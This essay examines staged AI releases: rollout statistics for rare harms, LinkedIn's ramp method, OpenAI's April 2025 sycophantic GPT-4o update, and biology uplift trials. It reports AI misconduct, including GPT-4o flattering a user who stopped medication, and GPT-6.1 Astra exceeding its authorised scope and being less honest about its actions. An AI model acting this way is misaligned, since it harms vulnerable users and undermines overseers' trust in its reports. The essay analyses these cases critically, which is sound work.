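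The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's review can actually stop a launch. But the company was under heavy scrutiny at the time, and one refusal doesn't show how many doubtful models have passed. OpenAI also worries that caution puts it at a disadvantage. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing the training and evaluation of its best models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and proposes that all laboratories should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

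### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was also unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It chose a narrower release, giving access to a group of large technology, security and financial companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

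Anthropic announced the programme as Project Glasswing and tied access to defensive work, such as finding flaws in the organisations' own products and in free software that many others depend on. The main partners would share what they learned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that cost would not be the main obstacle, and said it would report publicly on the results.

Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available. It would widen access to models of this kind only with better safeguards against dangerous outputs, which it intended to try first on a less capable Claude Opus model. That is a sensible use of stages, because a filter failure does less damage on a weaker model. But a filter that works well on a weaker model can still fail on a stronger one, which may give dangerous help in forms the filter was not tested on.

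Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, while OpenAI released Astra widely and restricted its most dangerous uses. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users the benefits sooner, but it works only if the restrictions hold against people trying to break them. Anthropic's approach depends less on filters and more on choosing the right organisations to give access to.

### Who gains from early access, and who agreed to the risk

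A bank with early access to a model that finds security flaws may fix its systems months before a smaller rival can use the model. Vetting favours organisations that have a security team, can prove who they are, and already do business with the AI company. A volunteer who maintains a free program used by many hospitals may need the model more but be less able to apply for it. The Belmont Report's principle of justice implies that an applicant's need should count for more than its size when access is granted.

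But early access can also help people who never get it. OpenAI officials said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, and that the flaws had been reported and fixed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from that work. The figures are the company's own, and press accounts of a similar effort on Linux disagree about whether it produced exploits for 948 vulnerabilities or patches for 948 "potential issues". Even so, using early access to find flaws in shared software, and paying for the search, is much fairer than letting a few companies protect only themselves.

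According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can download a model with published weights and remove its guardrails. They have a good point about routine work that a free model can do just as well, but the limits keep attackers from using skills that only the most advanced models have.

Consent gets less attention than access. Professional testers come closest to giving the informed consent an ethics board would want, since they know the model is risky and have chosen to test it. Employees are in a harder position, because an engineer whose whole team has switched to a new model can hardly refuse to use it. An ethics board would ask whether refusing could hurt her career.

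When vetted customers agree to early access, they also agree on behalf of other people. If a hospital's IT department joins an early-access programme, the patients whose records are on its network haven't agreed to it and probably don't know about it. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their usage train its models, which protects their data but doesn't prevent a model from damaging their systems.

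Hugging Face had no chance to agree either, and OpenAI couldn't have asked for its consent because it didn't know in advance whom its models would attack. A new car can similarly hit pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with it. When a company can't ask people first, it should at least tell them quickly what happened and pay for the damage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it investigates every failure of its safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses it outside the company where possible and appropriate. The word "appropriate" gives the company wide discretion not to disclose a failure.

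### Whether staging only delays harm

A sceptic could say that staged release only postpones the damage. Attackers can wait a few weeks for general access, find a way around the restrictions, or use a rival's model. GPT-2 supports this view, since outsiders copied the full model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. The delay also harms some defenders, such as a small company that is hacked while only vetted customers can use the tool that would have found the flaw.

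A common argument for delaying a release is that it gives defenders time, and in cybersecurity this is often right. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's developers can fix ten a week. If they get the model eight weeks before attackers do, only 20 flaws remain when the attacks start. With a two-week lead, 80 remain. If the developers lack early access or the staff to use it, the delay achieves almost nothing.

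By this measure, the few days between Astra's release to its first customers and its general release were nearly worthless. The restrictions on its hacking features could provide a much longer lead, but only while they work and no comparable model is freely available.

A fix also protects only the organisations that install it. A hospital that updates its computers once a year stays exposed for months after the developers publish a fix, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A burst of fixes can therefore make organisations that are slow to update less safe for a while. Early access would do more good if part of the lead time went to helping them install the updates.

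The reply is much weaker outside cybersecurity. Nobody can make people immune to a new virus in eight weeks, so a short head start in biology mainly helps the company strengthen the model's safeguards. With emotional dependence, there may be no defenders to benefit from a head start. If a new voice makes some people lonelier over three months, releasing it to one million users before the other nine million helps only if the company tracks the first million long enough to see the effect before expanding the release.

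## Detecting harm during a rollout

A company may release a new version to a few users first to find its faults before everyone has it. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones, which a small group of users may never encounter.

### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose again that a new version of a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. If each user has a chance p of being harmed and the first stage has n users, the chance that no one is harmed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 5,000 users, that chance is 39%, so the company will more likely than not see no cases.

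If a version harms one in 10,000 users, the company needs a stage of about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A stage that size would harm three people on average, which is uncomfortable to accept for the sake of detecting the problem. But if the company skipped the stage and released the same version to 1.2 billion users, it would harm about 120,000.

If the company sees no cases among n users, it can use the same formula to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate, p, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when n times p is about 3.

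| Users in the first stage | Chance of at least one case, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest plausible rate if there are no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 60 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

After a clean stage of 5,000 users, then, the rate could still be 6 in 10,000, or 720,000 people out of 1.2 billion.

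Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the company hears about every case. If it hears about one in ten, it needs 300,000 users for the same 95% chance, and about 30 of them will come to harm. The figures also assume that the early users resemble the later ones.

### Harms that also happen without the product

A single case is enough to show that a new version caused a harm only when that harm hardly ever occurs otherwise. If a chatbot sends a user's private messages to a stranger, the company can stop the rollout after one report. But if a user has a breakdown, the company can't tell from that case whether the chatbot contributed, because some people in any large group have breakdowns every week. It has to compare the rate of breakdowns among users of the new version with the rate in a control group on the old one.

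A standard approximation for the number of users needed in each group is n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect and σ² is the variance, which measures how much the outcome differs from one user to another. With the factor of 16, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a harm that either happens to a user, with probability p, or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small.

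If 0.10% of users suffer some harm in a month with the current version and the new version raises this to 0.12%, the variance is about 0.001 and the difference is 0.0002, so each group needs about 400,000 users. The control group would have about 400 cases and the other group about 480. Those 80 extra cases are just enough to distinguish the effect from chance, and the company would still miss it one time in five.

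OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. An update that increased the rate by a fifth would raise that number by 112,000, but a test would need about 570,000 users in each group to detect the increase reliably.

The company also has to recognise the cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose an automated system catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag about 630 real cases and 1,000 false ones. If real cases rose by a fifth, total flags would rise by less than 8%. To detect that increase, each group would need about 1.6 million users instead of 570,000.

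A company needs far fewer users if it measures the behaviour that might cause the harm rather than the harm itself. If it samples one conversation per user, it can detect a rise in flattery from 10% to 12% of conversations with only 3,600 users per group. This helps only if flattery leads to harm and somebody thinks of measuring it before launch.

### Choosing the speed of a rollout

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn tried to balance speed, quality and risk. The company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and the average one took four steps of about six days each to reach all users. Staff chose the steps and used over 300 different sequences in 2015.

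Xu and colleagues proposed that a team first give the new version to between 1% and 25% of users, just to check that it does no serious damage, and move on as soon as the risk looks small. The team would then spend at least a week at 50%, where the comparison between the old and new versions is most precise, before deciding whether to launch. Two later steps are optional: a day or so at a higher share to check that the servers can handle the load, and a long-term holdout, in which perhaps 5% of users keep the old version for a month or more.

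The comparison is most precise when half of users have the new version, because its variance is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of users with that version. This factor is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, so a test at 5% needs roughly five times as much traffic to be equally precise. Running the test longer at 5% is a poor substitute for raising the share. When LinkedIn polled its staff, most wrongly thought that two weeks at 5% would be more likely to give a clear result than one week at 10%.

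To decide whether a team may widen access to a share q, LinkedIn calculates a risk:

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

In this formula, δ is the relative change in a measure, such as revenue or visits, among the users the new version affects. The function g(r) is the share of all users it could affect, and h(q) is the share who would get it. Both have a minimum value, so a very bad version still counts as risky when it reaches few people. The team may go ahead if R(q) is no higher than the limit that the people responsible for the measure have set.

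For example, suppose a change cuts visits by 5% among the 40% of users who would see it at full release, and the limit on risk is 0.5%. At a quarter of traffic, the risk is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.5%, so the team may expand the release to that level. At half of traffic, the risk is 1%, so the team has to stop and fix the problem.

The vertical bars around δ mean a large rise counts as a risk too. Xu and colleagues included rises because they had seen many apparent improvements turn out to be bad. AI companies should do the same, since people may suddenly use a chatbot much more because it has become more useful or because it has become harder to stop using.

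But the formula suits revenue better than health because it uses an average. A change that causes a breakdown in one user in 10,000 will barely change the average of any metric.

### Checking the results every day

Checking a rollout's results every day with an ordinary statistical test is a mistake, because each look adds to the chance of a false alarm. A test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the company looks once. If the company looks five times as the data accumulate, and would stop at the first alarming result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

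Sequential tests set thresholds that allow for repeated checks of the data during a rollout. LinkedIn's version combines what staff expected beforehand with the data so far to score how well the evidence fits a tolerable risk and how well it fits a risk that is too high. The two scores add up to one. If the "tolerable" score for a wider step exceeds 0.83, the algorithm recommends that step. If the "too high" score exceeds 0.99 for every possible step, it recommends stopping. Otherwise the team waits another day.

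These thresholds limit the chance of wrongly approving a risky change to 20% and the chance of wrongly blocking a safe one to 1%. Xu and colleagues defend the imbalance by arguing that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the algorithm recommends going ahead.

That is a sensible way to test a job advert but dangerous for a companion chatbot. When the possible harm is serious and hard to undo, a company should reverse the two error rates and treat unclear evidence as a reason to wait. It should also avoid LinkedIn's way of combining more than a hundred measures, which lets a change proceed if 80% of them look tolerable and none looks clearly bad. Under that rule, a change could proceed even if a measure of users' distress was inconclusive.

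Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying 484 past experiments. The algorithm recommended widening 58% of them after one day at 5% of traffic, and in every case it would have made the same recommendation with a full week of data. It flagged 29% as too risky before they reached half of users. Experiments that did reach half of users took a median of 12 days in the replay, about half the actual time. The replay is good evidence that the early decisions were consistent, but it can't show that they were right, because nobody knew independently which experiments had hurt users.

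### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering went through several checks, including an A/B test, and passed nearly all of them. The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means trying to please users by agreeing with them, even when they are angry, deluded or about to do something rash.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also begun training the model with rewards for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

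Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skill at maths, coding, conversation and similar tasks. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block the launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and questions about high-stakes topics such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the product.

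The update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could show whether they were right, so it had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it went with the results.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints spread over the weekend. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT reportedly said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025)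 reported that all users had that version by late Tuesday.

The new version was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. That is a fast rollback by most standards. The rollout was also fast, reaching all of OpenAI's users in about a day, whereas LinkedIn would have kept a release at half of users for at least a week.

A slower rollout of OpenAI's update might have exposed fewer people before complaints arrived. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test measured whether people liked the update, and they did, so testing ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

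The few testers were better placed to catch this fault because flattery is common, unlike the breakdowns it might cause. If one answer in four is noticeably fawning, a tester who reads ten answers has a 94% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI had the evidence it needed from a few people but gave it too little weight.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a sharper disagreement. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tried a handful of them on users. Staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

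Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep people talking and to praise whatever they said. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success, and OpenAI released HH anyway.

The two accounts agree on the main facts. OpenAI stresses that it misread a signal from happy users, while the employees' account suggests that it also wanted those users to return more often, and both can be true. Either way, the lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's own published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy.

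The rollback also only partly removed the sycophancy, because the restored model, a March version called GG, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

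### Whether the promised tests have blocked a launch

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In July, Georgetown Law noted that nobody outside the company had verified the fixes, and that OpenAI had not disclosed who approved the April update or what score it had to reach.

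OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, did include sycophancy tests. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This is progress, but OpenAI did not say what score would have delayed the launch. It had also used a sycophancy score to reward the model in training. If the same grader was used for the test, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader.

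OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reports new tests of emotional reliance and mental health on the version of GPT-5 that had been ChatGPT's default since August 15. Only 51% of its answers on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health were acceptable. An update on October 3 raised these figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the August version's scores don't mean that most ordinary conversations went wrong. Still, for seven weeks the default model had a weakness that the launch tests had not measured. OpenAI then added both topics to its standard safety tests for future models.

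By July 2026, OpenAI was also simulating long conversations with troubled users. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the simulated mental health conversations complied with OpenAI's policies, up from 82% for GPT-5.5. In the self-harm conversations, Sol's rate was 86%, slightly below GPT-5.5's and well below GPT-5.4's 98%. The drop evidently didn't block the release, though it may mean little for typical users because the conversations are adversarial by design. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October that newer models had reached about 99%.

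The clearest case of a blocked launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, besides overstepping its authorised scope, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Deception was on the list of blocking problems from May 2025, so OpenAI kept at least that part of its promise. It doesn't appear to have announced stopping any launch because of flattery or emotional dependence. Perhaps no later model was bad enough, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold for blocking a launch.

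OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for some faults before users encounter them, by replaying past conversations with a new model. The GPT-5.6 team removed the last answer from real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model, Sol, write a replacement, and used automated graders to count violations. They forecast, for instance, that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break the harassment policy. When they checked the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates they knew, the typical forecast for banned content was off by a factor of 1.2. The Decoder reported that in tests on earlier GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time.

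This method can find faults in single answers with few resources, and it could have caught the April flattery if OpenAI had graded for it. It can't show what a user would have said next, or whether the user would have returned the next day and used the system for six hours.

### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Medical researchers had to work out when to stop an experiment long before software companies did. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. The patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the new drug, but the board reviews the results for each group at planned intervals. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

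The researchers write the stopping rules before the trial starts. One common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires much stronger evidence early in the trial than later. With five planned looks at the data, the difference between the groups must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first look but only about 2.0 at the last. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. Boards often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, which is the opposite of LinkedIn's preference.

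In 2002, a monitoring board recommended stopping a trial of combined hormone therapy in the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, because the breast cancer results had crossed the trial's boundary for harm. The treatment caused about eight extra cases per 10,000 women per year. Establishing this took more than 16,000 women and over five years, so a company shouldn't expect to detect a similarly small effect of a chatbot in a week.

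OpenAI's review of the April update lacked this system's two main features. The company that wanted to launch also interpreted the results, and it had published no rule specifying in advance which finding would stop the launch. Once people have seen a favourable A/B test, they can easily dismiss a few uneasy testers as fussy. A company could commit in writing beforehand to returning users to the old version if, say, flattery rises by more than two percentage points, and name the person who must do it.

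Software companies can withdraw a chatbot within a day, while doctors can't remove a drug that patients have already taken. A monitoring board that meets every few months would be too slow for a rollout, but automatic alarms and a few independent reviewers on call could do the same job.

Rollback gets harder as people grow attached to a version. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among its users, but restored it for paying subscribers because many people protested. It retired the model on February 13, 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes. One user, who says GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, called its removal "evil". A company that suspects its product causes dependence therefore has a strong reason to stop the rollout early, before removing the product can itself hurt people.

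### Harms that no short rollout detects

Some harms, such as emotional dependence, take longer to appear than the rollout lasts, and adding more users doesn't help. Frequent updates make these harms even harder to detect. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, roughly one every ten weeks, so a three-month study of one version would finish after the next had replaced it. A long-term holdout, in which a small group stays on an older version through several updates, would help. It would show the company the combined effect of the updates, but not the effect of each one.

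Other harms happen early enough to be caught during a rollout but go unreported. A user who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe will probably give it a thumbs-up. In March 2025, a month before the HH launch, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters can find such cases only when someone comes forward, so we can learn almost nothing about the true rate from this count. It also doesn't prove that the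 chatbot caused each crisis.

Harm to people who don't use the product is the hardest to detect, since they don't appear in the company's data. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that long conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had been linked to a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though without proof of cause. An A/B test can also miss much milder harm to others. If a new version helps its users write convincing scam emails, people in the control group will receive those emails as often as people in the test group. Both groups will lose the same amount of money, so the test will show no difference. To find this kind of harm, a company needs outside reports, for instance from banks or the police, and a way for people without accounts to complain.

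## User studies that inform release decisions

A company can't use a rollout to find out whether its model helps people make biological weapons, because a single success could be a catastrophe. Researchers can estimate part of that danger beforehand with a human uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. They usually assign participants at random to use either the model or ordinary tools, such as a web browser, give both groups the same task, and measure the uplift as the difference between the groups' results.

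Testing a model alone can't show how much it helps the people who use it. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. Some capability thresholds depend on how much a model helps such a beginner, so measuring this uplift gives fairly direct evidence about the safeguards a release needs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to its decision to apply the stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

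### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

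*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which is making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

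Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they saw was much lower, and they calculated that at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

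The results on partial progress were more informative. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 of 1,000 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 142 could do it with AI, though the true number could plausibly be from 74 to 262. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so its evidence is weaker than that of a planned analysis. The result suggests that mid-2025 models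 probably helped a little but not enormously.

### Why the result may not last

Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the share of correct answers was roughly three and a half times as high with AI.

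An obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing rather than reading. It fits the finding that both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge were the only barrier, the trial's result might hold for years, because a model that writes better text still can't give a beginner hands-on practice.

However, the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' transcripts. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model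 recommended the right ones.

Better models can remove that barrier, so a company shouldn't cite the 2025 trial as evidence that its 2026 model is safe. The trial is still useful as a baseline because it showed roughly how many novices succeed without AI, a number experts had badly overestimated. Researchers can use that result to plan the next trial.

### Protecting participants and everyone else

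The Active Site participants faced mostly ordinary laboratory risks. Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent, completed safety training, and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent.

They also worked with stand-ins: human cells free of known human pathogens, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and a virus that doesn't cause disease. The tasks used separate materials, so nobody took a single virus through the whole process. This made the trial safer but less realistic, as did supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

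*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets a useful standard for such tasks: no likely mistake should produce anything hazardous. A safe correct procedure isn't enough, because novices will often get it wrong. In the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it, but the group was far too small to support a firm conclusion. The laboratory's human-subjects board approved the study, and the researchers recommend such review even where the law doesn't require it.

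An uplift study measures a danger to people outside the study. A trial could be safe for its volunteers, yet its published transcripts could help someone make a virus. US ethics boards aren't supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board could approve such a trial without considering its worst possible consequence.

Active Site divided the review between Advarra, which reviewed the study as research on people, and a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing, and authorised publication. The project also had an institutional biosafety committee, which normally checks how a laboratory handles biological materials, but Hong and colleagues don't describe its decisions.

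This arrangement was sensible but had two weaknesses. First, two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. An ethics board would exclude a member with a conflicting interest from the decision. Second, the advisory board had documented authority over publication but was only consulted on the design, so it's unclear whether anyone could have stopped the trial because of the danger to outsiders.

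That danger was probably small in this case. Active Site gave 77 members of the public AI models without their usual safety classifiers, but only on study devices during study hours, and many biology students learn the same techniques. A trial in which teams of experts used AI to design new pathogens would be much riskier, and reviewers would need the power to refuse it before it began.

Secrecy can also go too far, because outsiders can't check whether an unpublished trial justified a company's release decision. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The practitioners discussed 16 studies and didn't expect to publish three of them, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee proposed giving sensitive details only to vetted readers, with an advisory board to judge the risk. Zhang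 and colleagues published overall results but no operational details, arguing that concealment would make it harder to develop safeguards.

### Trials that take longer than releases

Four people worked on the eight-week Active Site trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before it could begin. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. One of its organisers, writing for METR, argues that a shortage of skilled staff limits such trials more than money does, since leading biology benchmarks cost comparable amounts, from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

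Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A company that plans to deploy a model within days or a few weeks of finishing training can't wait for a study like this.

The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months, independent of release dates. Each trial could cover several models. Between trials, companies would run quicker benchmarks on every new model and use the trial results to interpret the scores. If a model scored high on a benchmark but produced little uplift in a trial, a similar score for the next model would be less alarming.

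A user study of one model is a safe guide to the next only if both models fail in the same ways. If the new model stops recommending the wrong DNA fragments, for example, it might help novices much more even though its benchmark score rises only a little.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also think that a trial for every release is unworkable. They make a promising suggestion to use large trials to find exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then build quick tests around those points. While preparing their pilot, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A benchmark could show each new model pictures of laboratory equipment and check whether the model gives usable instructions.

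The METR proposal applies only if the company can substantially reverse its release. If a trial finds more uplift than expected from a hosted model, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal does not work for published weights, because nobody can recall them. It also does not work if the possible harm is too great to risk even briefly, or if the next trial is too far away.

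The Active Site results came out almost eight months after the first session. If later trials took as long, a company whose model just missed one trial could wait up to six months for the next to start and another eight for published results. Organisers could share early findings with companies, but the companies would still need stronger safeguards ready to switch on. The METR post recommends developing these safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took months to build.

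### When the model changes during the study

Unannounced model updates complicate ethics review and can also distort the results of an uplift study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests even though its name had not changed.

Suppose a model helps 40% of participants finish a task in the first month and, after an update, 60% in the second. With equal numbers in each month, the average is 50%, which describes neither version. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a service that changed during the study. If some participants get the update earlier than others, the comparison itself may be misleading.

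An update can also make the study plan inaccurate after the ethics board has approved it. The board may have accepted the study because earlier tests showed that the model refused dangerous requests and responded sensibly to distress. If the company relaxes the refusals in the fifth week, participants may see material that the board didn't anticipate and the consent form doesn't cover.

Active Site deliberately let the available models change during its study. It defined the AI that participants could use by company and model family, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. This was a fair way to study what novices could do with the best models available that summer. But GPT-5 was added about two weeks before the study ended and Opus 4.1, by the paper's dates, only four days before, so the results provide very little evidence about either. Hong and colleagues also don't say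 whether Advarra reviewed the new models separately.

The practitioners mainly recommend that companies guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the whole study. This makes the result clearer and keeps the board's description accurate, though the model may be out of date by the end. For a decision about one particular model, this drawback is acceptable. Researchers who also want to study a new release could add a separate group for it, as some medical trials do for new drugs, instead of mixing it with the old version.

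### Phased rollouts as natural experiments

One practitioner suggested that researchers could gather evidence more cheaply by comparing people who already have a new model with people who are still waiting for it. Companies often can't give a model to everyone at once, so the two groups form without researchers assigning people to them. This is called a natural experiment.

Comparing early users with those still waiting is fair only if the order of access has little to do with who the users are. A company without enough servers for everyone might create two similar groups if it started with half of its regions, chosen for technical reasons. The rollout of GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor experiment because it began with cybersecurity customers. The wait must also be long enough for an effect to appear. Even a good natural experiment would suit questions about work or learning better than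 questions about weapons, because it would be irresponsible to wait and see which group carried out more attacks.

Paskov and colleagues don't say what ethics review such a study would need, but the Common Rule's definitions mostly determine this. Suppose a company gives a new tutoring model to half its regions in March and the rest in June. A university researcher who later analyses only anonymous totals would normally not need approval from a review board. A researcher who receives chat logs with account names usually would need approval, though the board might waive the consent requirement.

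The answer changes if the researcher helps decide who waits. Choosing the regions at random, or keeping some waiting until July to get clearer results, would turn the rollout into an experiment on its users, even if the company carried it out. Cornell's handling of the Facebook study suggests that a board might still decide that its researcher wasn't involved. But the board should review the whole plan, including whether students in the waiting regions would miss help before an exam and who would stop the rollout if the tutor taught students badly.

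The timing of the review matters as much as the definitions. If a board first sees a study when the researcher asks for the logs, it can still protect the users' privacy, but it can't change what has already happened to them.

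## Who can refuse approval

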